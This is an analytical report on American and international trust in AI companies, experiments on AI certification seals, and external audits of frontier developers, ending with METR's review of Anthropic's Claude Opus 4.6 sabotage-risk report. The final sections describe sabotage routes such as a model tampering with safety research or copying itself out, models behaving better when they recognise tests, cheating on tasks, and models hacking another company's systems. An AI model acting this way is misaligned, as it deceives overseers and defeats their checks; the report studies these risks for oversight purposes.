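Few Americans think AI companies are open about risk. In a May 2026 poll of 1,048 US adults for the research firm Morning Consult, *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) found that only 13% agreed that the companies are "upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products". When offered a list of criticisms, 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. At least 54% therefore endorsed neither statement, which suggests that having no settled view is more common than outright disbelief.

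### How much Americans trust the companies

Most surveys measure trust in the companies, which is easier to ask about than belief in a particular claim. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey with Bentley University in which 27% of respondents trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 or 2024. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% in 2025 to 20%, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

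The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Democrats are now more doubtful than Republicans (65% against 53%), which was not the case in 2024.

The largest survey comes from a developer, Anthropic (2026), which had the polling firm YouGov question almost 52,000 people. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and no other institution on the list scored lower. Independent experts scored 43%. The result is unflattering to Anthropic's industry, but the company also used the findings to promote its own proposal for mandatory independent testing. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% had little or no trust in the people in charge.

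| Survey | Date and sample | Whom, and to do what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nov–Dec 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | AI companies, to decide how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 2026, 5,119 adults | US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 33% have at least some confidence |
| Laughlin | May 2026, 1,048 adults | AI companies, to use AI responsibly | Distrust exceeds trust by 14 points |
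| Gallup | 2026, US adults | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27% trust them "a lot" or "some" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept 2026, US adults | Leaders of AI companies, in general | 24% have "a lot" or "some" trust |

The results depend partly on where the pollster draws the line. If Pew's "some" didn't count as confidence, its 33% would shrink to 8%.

### Whom people want to do the checking

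Verasight polled 1,690 US adults about AI rules on 18 and 19 June 2026 (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). It found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results. When asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for themselves, 43% thought these were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% weren't sure.

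Many Americans would give AI companies some role in safety. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, 48% wanted the government to and 37% wanted each company to. Respondents could evidently choose more than one. When asked who should write the rules, 54% chose the government, 53% thought companies should agree on a shared set, and only 16% would let each company write its own.

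### Where the numbers mislead

"Businesses" includes supermarkets and banks that use a chatbot, so Gallup's 27% is weak evidence of how much people trust frontier developers. Large companies of all kinds do badly in surveys. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,001 adults, 20% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, down from 32% in 2020. The figure was 17% for big business in general and 9% for Congress. These results fit Dario Amodei's view that the distrust is older than AI, though they don't show how much AI has added.

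Morning Consult has found that people distrust AI companies as a group, but its tracking polls also show that more people trust Anthropic and OpenAI than distrust them. The tracking polls ask whether people trust each brand to do the right thing. In March and April 2026, 17% trusted Anthropic, 9% distrusted it, and 73% didn't know or had no opinion. For OpenAI, 32% trusted it, 23% didn't, and 44% had no view. The results probably differ because people who know nothing about Anthropic can still have an opinion about "AI companies".

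Questions about chief executives have the same weakness. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes a CNBC and Generation Lab survey in which about three-quarters of Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. But in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), only 59% of adults under 30 had heard of Claude, so some of the people who don't trust Amodei have probably never heard of his company's main product.

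According to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), more than two-thirds of the young people in the CNBC survey distrusted each of seven technology executives. Such uniform distrust doesn't reflect the large differences that the Future of Life Institute's July index found between their companies' safety practices. People who know the brands do distinguish between them somewhat. Elon Musk's xAI, which got an F in that index, was the fifth most distrusted of the 3,198 brands Morning Consult tracks, counting only people who had heard of each brand. That distrust might have more to do with opinions of Musk than with xAI's safety tests.

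Support for audits is also easy to overstate, because people can say yes to a pollster without giving anything up. When respondents to Anthropic's survey had to choose the three measures that would do most to ensure AI benefits humanity, 29% picked independent watchdogs with real power, fewer than chose holding companies legally liable for harm (47%) or putting safety before growth (44%). These answers are consistent with 89% support for independent review, but they suggest that many supporters don't consider it a priority.

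Hearing the other side may reduce support too. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters one argument for and one against government testing of AI models before release, and 59% were in favour. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it had no reason to want a low number. But the arguments can't explain the whole gap with Verasight's 89%. The institute asked about government testers, and 18% chose its "not sure" option, whereas every respondent in Verasight's results is either for or against.

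Mentioning a general downside reduces support for safety rules less than one might expect. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But most respondents would not bear that downside themselves, so I'd put more weight on a poll that asked whether they would wait six months for a better chatbot or pay more for it.

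People are much less sure about particular disputes. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) explains that the June survey took place while Anthropic and the US government were disputing the safety of a new model. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% of respondents chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. This last answer seems sensible for people who could not see the evidence. Broad support for outside checks therefore doesn't tell us whom the public would believe when the checker and the company disagree.

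### Trust outside the United States

Americans are unusually suspicious. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. Across those countries, 48% trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data, and 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure for government was 81% in Singapore but 31% in the United States, the lowest of all. (Even this varies with the pollster: in a Pew survey the same spring, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively.)

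Morning Consult measured net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries by subtracting the share of people who distrust it from the share who trust it. Net trust was 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. In Japan, trust and use have risen together. A University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, also in the Stanford report, found that trust in AI and its use at work are both high in countries such as India and Nigeria. The survey's online sample overrepresents educated city-dwellers in some poorer countries, but the researchers say the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education.

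Using AI doesn't automatically make people suspicious of it. People in Southeast Asian countries are optimistic about AI and confident in their governments, as one would expect if official reassurance works better than a company's promises. Their governments may also deserve more confidence, and survey results alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Has reassurance made people calm?

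Murray Edelman's theory holds that gestures can quiet the public whether or not they reduce a threat. If quiet means a lack of worry, evidence from the United States fits the theory poorly. Developers have published safety frameworks and system cards for years, yet the share of Americans in Gallup's survey who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. But developers have also issued warnings during this time, and their models have broken into other companies' systems, so these trends don't isolate the effect of reassurance.

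A White House meeting in September 2026 provides a rougher but more specific test. President Trump said that several technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, which is close to the kind of gesture Edelman described. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, two-thirds thought the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that month that 64% held this view, almost the same as the 63% Pew had found in February.

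Views of AI did improve in one poll. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. The timing fits the theory that the constitution reassured people, but a single month's change could have many causes. Testing the theory would require comparing people who had heard of the constitution with people who hadn't.

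The ABC poll partly fits Edelman's prediction that people are easier to reassure about dangers they can't observe. In the poll, 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. People may think extinction is unlikely, though, without anyone having reassured them. Wording also matters, since 73% told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The largest share in the ABC poll, 73%, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and by then such break-ins had been in the news for months.

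Edelman's theory is about protest, though, and people can grumble in private without protesting. Much of the protest about AI is about data centres. In the ABC poll, 72% opposed building one in their own community. Residents can see the building and read their electricity bills, so Edelman would expect reassurance to fail there. Safeguards against biological weapons are a better test of his theory, but these surveys don't show whether anyone has become less politically active because a developer promised to maintain such safeguards.

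### Why people use products from companies they distrust

In February 2026, Pew found that 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used one and in 2026 whether they ever do, so the figures, if anything, understate the rise. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in which 51% had used AI for research, up from 37% a year earlier. The share who trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time stayed at about 21%.

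Many chatbot users may not distrust AI companies. If 59% of adults lack confidence in the companies and 49% use chatbots, the overlap could be as small as 8% of adults. Asking users directly gives better evidence. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, about the same as the share of all adults (half).

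One explanation is resignation. People may think AI will arrive whatever they do, so they might as well use it. In May, two-thirds of Americans told CBS News (2026) that government policy probably or certainly won't ensure appropriate use of AI. A Future of Life Institute survey (2025) found that Americans see advanced AI as inevitable, although nearly three-quarters want its development to be slow and heavily regulated. Some people may therefore want strict rules but have given up on getting them. But half of adults still don't use chatbots, and 60% of those non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, so refusing is clearly possible for many people.

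Usefulness may also outweigh worry. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, while 57% said it was bad for society. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,000 adults in which 35% agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks and 37% disagreed. Worry does keep some people from using AI. Among the non-users Pew surveyed, 54% gave privacy as a major reason and 45% gave inaccurate information.

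Another explanation is that people may use AI without consenting to how companies develop it. Someone who stopped asking a chatbot for recipes would barely change the risk of a biological attack, so she can reasonably keep using it and vote for stricter rules. Anthropic's survey supports this explanation best. About 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted every institution more than other people did and were less inclined to slow AI down, yet 74% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating it, compared with 71% of the public. Early adopters differ from other people in many ways, so later users may not share their views.

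These explanations can all be true of different people, or of one person on different days. Following the same people over time would help distinguish the explanations. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same core questions to its survey panel in February–March and June–July 2026, and broke down the answers by AI use. Researchers could track panel members who start using AI between two such surveys. If usefulness outweighs worry, the new users should still name the same dangers but rate the benefits higher, and should quit if the product gets worse. If they are withholding political consent, their support for regulation should not fall, however much they like the product. If they are resigned, they should believe that nothing they do matters. An experiment could test for resignation directly by telling a random half of respondents that a strict safety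 law has a real chance of passing. Resigned people should become more willing to campaign for it, while people who are content with AI as it is should not.

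## Does a seal, audit or test result change how much people trust an AI system?

About nine in ten Americans told Verasight that they wanted independent reviews of the most powerful AI systems, but a poll can't show how they would respond to a reviewer's conclusions. Researchers have studied a simpler version of the question by attaching a seal of approval to an AI system and asking people how much they trust it. The seal raised trust in some experiments and had no effect in others. Most of the systems were fictional, such as a program that screens job applications, and none of the experiments used an audit of a frontier developer.

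### Labels on systems people never used

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Each respondent picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, which digital services can earn by passing an audit, and asked respondents to rate their trust again. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

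These effects are small to medium, and the design may have inflated them. The same people rated the same systems before and after seeing a label, so many could probably guess which answer the researchers hoped for. No comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing a label. The foundation behind the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the cost of the sample but had no part in the design or analysis.

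The audit behind this label covers security, data protection, continuity of service and fair treatment of users, but not accuracy. Some of the 12 people Scharowski et al. interviewed separately noticed this omission and warned that a label alone could lead to "blind trust". One dismissed the criteria as "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah." The label still increased survey respondents' trust in AI for decisions such as medical diagnoses.

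In an online experiment, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (*In seal we trust?*, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to how much people trusted an AI system. Trust did rise if people trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has some property, but they also understood those seals the least.

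The best evidence in favour of labels comes from three experiments by de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*. In the first two, participants imagined applying to a company where an AI called MyJob decides who gets an interview. Some saw a label certifying MyJob as trustworthy AI and others saw no label. All then rated their cognitive trust (whether MyJob is competent), affective trust (with items such as "MyJob cares about my well-being") and intention to use such systems on seven-point scales.

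The researchers recruited 128 people for the first experiment through social media and direct messages. The label raised cognitive trust by 0.95 points, affective trust by 0.84 and intention to use by 1.10. In the second experiment, with 232 people recruited the same way, the same label raised cognitive trust by 2.06 points. The effect on cognitive trust more than doubled with no obvious explanation in the design, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

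The second experiment also included a longer label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. This label raised cognitive trust by a further 0.55 points, even though the list contained no test results and the short label already implied that MyJob had met the criteria. Participants trusted the system more because they saw the names of the principles, which any developer could print.

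The third experiment deserves the most weight. It had 846 participants, nearly all living in the UK, and roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. People who saw the longer label rated their cognitive trust at 5.06 on average, compared with 4.27 for people who didn't, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But the wording favored the label. De Almeida and colleagues told everyone that such labels indicate a trustworthy system, and told the comparison group that theirs "has not received a certification label", so that both groups would know labels existed. Products on the market without a seal rarely carry such a notice.

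Participants then rated another system that had no label. Those who had just seen a labelled system rated their cognitive trust in the unlabelled one at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among those who had seen no label, and their intention to use it was also lower. Certifying one product can therefore reduce trust in its competitors. That reaction is right if the competitors would have failed the audit, but unfair to a company still waiting to be audited.

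A label with several grades avoids some of this ambiguity. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 German speakers rated invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products carried a red, yellow or green light for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and others carried no label. The better the grade, the more people trusted the product, intended to use it and were willing to pay for it. Advertising slogans made no difference. People who thought they knew a lot about AI reacted more strongly to both green and red lights.

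Participants trusted unlabelled products about as much as those with a yellow label, whereas Grossman's theory of disclosure predicts that buyers will assume the worst about a seller who discloses nothing. Pfeuffer regards this as a bias. It would be one if unlabelled products were usually worse than yellow-labelled ones, but the products were fictional, so we can't know whether they were. If real customers behave this way, a developer that expects a red label does better by staying out of a voluntary scheme, which is a good argument for Pfeuffer's proposal to make graded labels compulsory.

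### What happens once people use the system

*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the research by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes another experiment, run online, in which 644 people used an AI system themselves to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, people rated their trust in certified systems at 3.53 on average and in uncertified ones at 3.19. Certification also lowered their vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67.

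After people had used the AI, certification no longer directly affected their trust, which depended most on how reliable the system had been. But when a certified and an uncertified system performed equally badly, the certified one disappointed people more, and this disappointment lowered their trust. A company that gets a poor product certified may therefore gain trust at first but lose more of it later.

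This correction depends on people seeing the mistakes. They can see when an AI misidentifies bacteria if somebody gives them the right answer, but an ordinary customer will never find out whether a chatbot's safeguards against biological weapons work. Without that feedback, the extra trust and the lower vigilance would persist, and certificates would have their most lasting effect on the claims that the public is least able to check. The bacteria study didn't test this.

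One result did favour certification. When the system was unreliable, people followed its correct advice more often if it had a certificate. This shows better judgement only if they didn't also follow more of the wrong advice, since someone who accepted every piece of advice would also follow all the correct advice.

### Proofs and imaginary money

People can say they trust a product without being willing to risk anything on it. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, therefore asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to a bank's investment adviser. One group's adviser was a program called FinBot, and they were told nothing about its quality. A second group read that TÜV, a German organisation well known for inspecting cars, had certified FinBot. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed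 that FinBot worked correctly, and a fourth had a human adviser.

The proof should have been the most persuasive. A tester can try only a limited number of cases, but formal verification covers every possible input. It could establish, for example, that FinBot never recommends a risky portfolio to a client who wants to avoid risk. (It could not establish that the portfolio will make money.)

Neither the certificate nor the proof noticeably changed participants' trust. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.16 without any information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, and differences this small could easily be chance. People shown the proof did feel they had a clearer idea of how FinBot worked, even though the researchers had explained the proof only briefly, but this does not seem to have given them a reason to trust it.

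The amounts people invested give little support to Tausch and colleagues' suggestion that seals may influence behaviour without people noticing. The median investment was €65,000 in the FinBot with a proof and €50,000 in each of the others, but the averages differed less, ranging from about €51,700 without any information to €56,000 with the proof. If the seals had no effect, differences in the averages at least this large would still occur by chance more than half the time. Slightly more people invested nothing in the group with the proof (7.5%) than in the group without information (5.4%).

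The inheritance was also imaginary, so the amounts people invested are closer to another stated opinion than to behaviour. Still, people who said they trusted their adviser more did invest more, and trust accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in the amounts. The researchers plan to run a version with incentives and a longer explanation of the proof.

At the end, the researchers told half of the participants that their adviser had earned 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. They gave the market as one reason for these returns. Participants then rated the dependability of successful advisers at 4.91 on a seven-point scale and that of unsuccessful ones at 3.42. The returns, though partly luck, changed participants' opinions far more than a mathematical proof had.

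A client can reasonably judge a financial adviser by results if the adviser makes many investments and the client remembers that markets fluctuate. Results are a very poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, so a public that learns mainly from outcomes will tend to trust a reckless AI developer until something goes wrong.

Explaining how a system works may not raise trust either. OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?* describes an experiment in which 436 people used an AI that recommended breakfasts. Explanations improved their scores on a test of how the AI worked but did not significantly raise trust. A seal improved neither test scores nor trust. Trust was 3.86 among people who saw the seal and 3.89 among those who saw neither a seal nor an explanation.

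### Why do the results differ?

The table compares the six experiments for which the type of system is known.

| Experiment | System | When people rated their trust | Effect of the seal or label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski et al. | High-stakes and low-stakes uses of the respondent's choice | Before and after seeing the label, without using the system | Up 9 points out of 100 for high stakes, 7 for low |
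| de Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | Screening applicants, or recommending music | Without using the system | Up about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale |
| Pfeuffer | Smart fridges and voice assistants | Without using the system | Rose from red to green |
| OwnYourAI, bacteria study | Identifying bacteria | Before and after use | Up 0.34 points before use, no direct effect afterwards |
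| Tausch and colleagues | Investment adviser | Without using the system | None |
| OwnYourAI, breakfast study | Breakfast recommendations | After use | None |

Experience with the system explains part of the pattern. Both experiments that measured trust after use found no direct effect of a seal, presumably because people then had better evidence than the seal. Experience can't explain why the investment adviser's certificate failed to raise trust, since nobody had used that adviser either.

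The issuer may matter, as Wischnewski and colleagues found in 2024. When Scharowski et al. asked who should award a label, 49% of respondents named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. The breakfast seal was new and had no well-known institution behind it. But TÜV is well known in Germany, and its certificate did not increase trust in FinBot. Perhaps people trust TÜV to judge brakes but not AI systems. TÜV was not yet certifying AI systems at the time, and the researchers used its name to make the study feel realistic.

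Low stakes don't seem enough to explain why the breakfast seal failed. A label raised trust in a music recommender, and when de Almeida and colleagues randomly assigned people to high-stakes or low-stakes systems, the label worked about equally well for both. The label in the Swiss survey did have a larger effect on high-stakes uses, but trust in these started lower and had more room to rise. For example, willingness to use AI rose from 36 to 64 for hiring and from 75 to 80 for comparing prices.

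The text that accompanied the labels probably mattered more. MyJob's label came with an assurance that experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. People who read about FinBot's certificate learned that it "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and the proof also came with a caveat. More detail raised trust when it listed admirable principles, so the effect may depend on whether the detail is favorable, not on how much there is. No one has yet tested the same seal on the same system with and without a caveat, which would settle the question at fairly low cost.

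If this explanation is right, certifiers that disclose what they didn't check would do less for a company's reputation than certifiers that don't. Because companies choose their certifiers, they would have an incentive to hire the less open ones.

### References nobody follows

A developer can also make a claim look checkable without a certifier. In a 2025 experiment on AI search with a sample representative of the US population, Li and Aral found that reference links made people trust the AI's answers more, even when the links were wrong or the AI had made them up. Careful readers can use a link to check an answer, but others may assume that the answer is correct because somebody could check it.

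Li and Aral also tried highlighting how confident the AI was in its statements. This lowered trust in the answers whether the confidence was high or low. If the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy, people should have trusted the confident statements more than the doubtful ones. So false references raised trust and information about uncertainty lowered it, largely regardless of whether the answer was right.

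The result for search answers may not extend to system cards, even though system cards contain many references, appendices and statements of uncertainty. A search answer is only a few sentences long, and few members of the public will open a system card at all. The result is more relevant to a company's blog post that links to a system card. Readers might trust the post more because of the link, even if the evidence behind it is weak.

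Disclosure can help people when it gives them information about real differences in quality. In a simulated market, researchers varied how many AI products were secretly low-quality and how much participants could see about them, then compared participants' choices with those of an ideal buyer who applies Bayes' rule. Hidden quality harmed adoption, while partial disclosure could improve people's decisions overall. This is encouraging for AI safety, where confidential details rule out full disclosure. However, participants were choosing products for themselves, whereas the worst harms from a frontier model could fall on people who never chose it.

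### More trust or better calibrated trust?

Most of these experiments measure whether trust goes up. Measuring whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how trustworthy a system is, requires comparing people's trust in reliable and unreliable systems. Suppose people rate their trust in five reliable and five unreliable AI systems at 50 out of 100 each. If a seal appears on all ten and raises each rating to 60, average trust rises by ten points, but people are no better at telling the systems apart. If an accurate seal appears only on the reliable five, it might raise their ratings to 65 and lower the others to 35. The average stays at 50, so a researcher who looked only at average trust would rate this seal below the first, even though only this one helps people tell which systems to use.

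Experiments with invented products can't distinguish these cases. MyJob had no real applicants, so we can't tell whether a trust score of 5.06 was too high or too low. Pfeuffer assigned the coloured lights to products at random and deliberately set no criteria for a green one. Participants responded sensibly to what she told them, which shows that people understand a traffic-light label. Real labels would help them choose better products only if the lights were accurate.

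Even an accurate seal can lead people to trust a system too much or too little. How much a seal should affect trust depends on how many bad systems also get one, and participants in the MyJob experiments had no information about how often applicants fail. If they had known that nearly every applicant gets the label, they might rightly have given it little weight.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, object that researchers often study calibration through general trust ratings, without objective evidence of the system's performance. In their own experiment, 418 people from a representative UK sample worked through 15 cases with an AI that classifies skin lesions and explains its answers. The design separates people's prior expectations of the AI from what they then see it do. Researchers can also compare people's trust with the AI's actual performance,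 which they could not do in the MyJob and fridge experiments. Of the experiments on certification, the bacteria study comes closest to making this comparison, because its researchers varied the system's reliability and recorded whether people followed correct advice.

Skin lesions suit this kind of research because each case has a known right answer. Nobody knows the chance that a frontier model will help someone build a weapon, but an experimenter could still test whether people distinguish between strong and weak evidence for a claim about that risk.

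Outside reviews of frontier developers could be used to test whether readers respond to a reviewer's findings or only to the fact that a review took place. METR endorsed one of Anthropic's "very low" risk ratings from February 2026, with reservations, but found inadequate support for another. A reader who treated METR's involvement as a seal would trust both ratings equally, while a calibrated reader would trust the endorsed rating more but still have some doubts about it. The experiments on seals don't show which kind of reader is more common, or how much of METR's criticism a newspaper headline would include.

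Many of these experiments ask whether people intend to use the product, a question that would also miss part of an audit's effect. An audit could change what someone believes about a developer's safeguards, or how they vote, without changing how often they use its chatbot.

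## What do outside evaluators get to see, and what may they publish?

METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk ratings reached the public because Anthropic gave METR unpublished material and then chose not to block their publication. External evaluators, which test a developer's models or review its evidence, mostly work on terms they have negotiated with the developer, and those terms limit what anyone can learn from their reports.

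### From a private fact to public evidence

Suppose a developer tests its monitoring software by planting harmful actions in its own systems, and the software catches 60% of them. The public doesn't know this figure. Before the public can learn it from anyone but the developer, an evaluator has to get access to the monitor, choose how to test it, and decide whether 60% is good enough. The developer then asks for redactions, and the evaluator publishes the rest.

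A developer can influence each of these steps, starting with access, because it usually decides whom to let in. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had worked with it on earlier evaluations, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Access can also come late. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI. Reuters reports that they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. The gaps may have been accidental, but the investigators would have missed that material if they had kept to the original two days.

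A developer influences an outside evaluator's method if it frames the question. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports by looking for weaknesses in the argument Anthropic had written, so it spent most of its time on the dangers Anthropic had chosen to discuss.

Conclusions can change when the developer comments on a draft. Some of this feedback is useful, because evaluators make mistakes and the developer knows its own systems. But METR and Redwood also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that their decisions about drafting and redaction were affected by a worry that developers might stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

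Redactions show readers that something is missing, if the evaluator is free to mark them, but a document without redactions can still leave out most of its evidence. Anthropic asked for no specific redactions in its February 2026 chapter on automated research, yet METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the chapter relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey results.

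A developer that can veto publication can make itself look better than it should, even if every published review is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews of a company, five favourable and five critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. Readers then see five favourable reviews and only two critical ones.

### How much does an auditor take on trust?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit justifies. Auditors rely heavily on what the company says at low levels and check nearly everything directly at high levels. The level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so a high-level audit could find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

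| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible, as of January 2026? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, testing several versions of a model remotely and reading some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself, including how it trained the model and whether staff follow its written policies | Yes | $300,000–600,000 |
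| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with samples of logs and training data, records of decisions, and staff interviews | That the areas it didn't sample resemble the ones it did, and that the company isn't actively deceiving it | By mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to every model and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring tools work, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | No, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
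| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Almost nothing from the company, only that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | No, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assume that significant investment begins soon. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in more auditing.

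Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off on its contractor platforms for almost a year. At AAL-1, an auditor checking that the filters ran everywhere would have tested the public product, found them working, and accepted the company's word about the other platforms. At AAL-2, the auditor would have found the problem only if the contractor platforms were in its sample. At AAL-3, the auditor could have seen every deployment and would probably have noticed the missing filters. AAL-4 would have added little, because it is meant to catch companies that hide platforms on purpose, and Anthropic wasn't hiding these.

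Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for cases where an auditor examines a company's best-known system and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company. They describe three related ways an audit can miss risks. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so that the tested system no longer exists. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for instance when software chains many harmless-looking requests into a harmful project. Or the public product may be secure while the files that contain the model are easy to steal, and a thief can run a stolen model without the safeguards. For these reasons they want auditors to assess whole companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions.

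Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and the most advanced developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. Both recommendations are modest, because audits at these levels are unlikely to detect a company that sets out to deceive. They can find honest errors, sloppiness and, at AAL-2, cherry-picked results. A member of the public who suspects deliberate fraud would need at least an AAL-3 audit, and Brundage and colleagues accept that a very skeptical party would not rely even on that when the stakes were very high.

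### METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. It first made general claims about the model's training, test results and limited abilities. It then went through eight ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model tampering with safety research or copying itself out of the company, and argued that each contributed little risk.

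METR received the full report on 11 February, along with a draft review by Anthropic's internal critics, and published its findings on 12 March. It graded each claim on the quality of the reasoning and the adequacy of the information, and separately said whether it agreed with the claim. This separation is useful because a claim can be true even when the argument for it is weak.

METR agreed with the overall rating. It fully agreed that five of the eight routes to catastrophe contributed little risk, and mostly agreed about the other three. It also agreed that Anthropic's tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but was much less sure how much those tests could have detected.

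One reason was that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and METR thought it could learn little from the results unless Anthropic also measured how often the model recognised the scenarios as tests and whether this changed its behaviour. METR had also seen bad behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. In METR's measurements, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although METR's methods for detecting cheating differed between the two models. On a separate set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a programming task is very different from sabotage, but it suggested that the assessment could have missed other things.

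METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR also pointed out that Anthropic's survey of 16 employees had been less unanimous than it looked. Three had at first said that the model could probably be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two had said that this was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but the follow-up may also have pressured them. Anyone could have found this without special access, because the original answers were in the model's public system card, but the risk report gave only "0 of 16".

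Access mattered more for other points. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 that the older model's good record was reassuring about the new one. After Anthropic privately described how the training had changed, METR concluded that the differences were too large for much reassurance. METR also made practical recommendations, such as that Anthropic monitor nearly all internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10%.

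Mostly, though, Anthropic's private explanations eased METR's doubts, leading it to drop some objections and downgrade others. METR also said the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions. Readers can't check Anthropic's explanations, so they are relying on METR's judgement on these points.

Anthropic had a general right to veto the review and could redact sensitive information from it. It didn't use the veto and made only one redaction, for which METR reworded a minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between the two models. The reworded text therefore concerned both a trade secret and evidence about risk. METR said the missing detail didn't affect any major conclusion.

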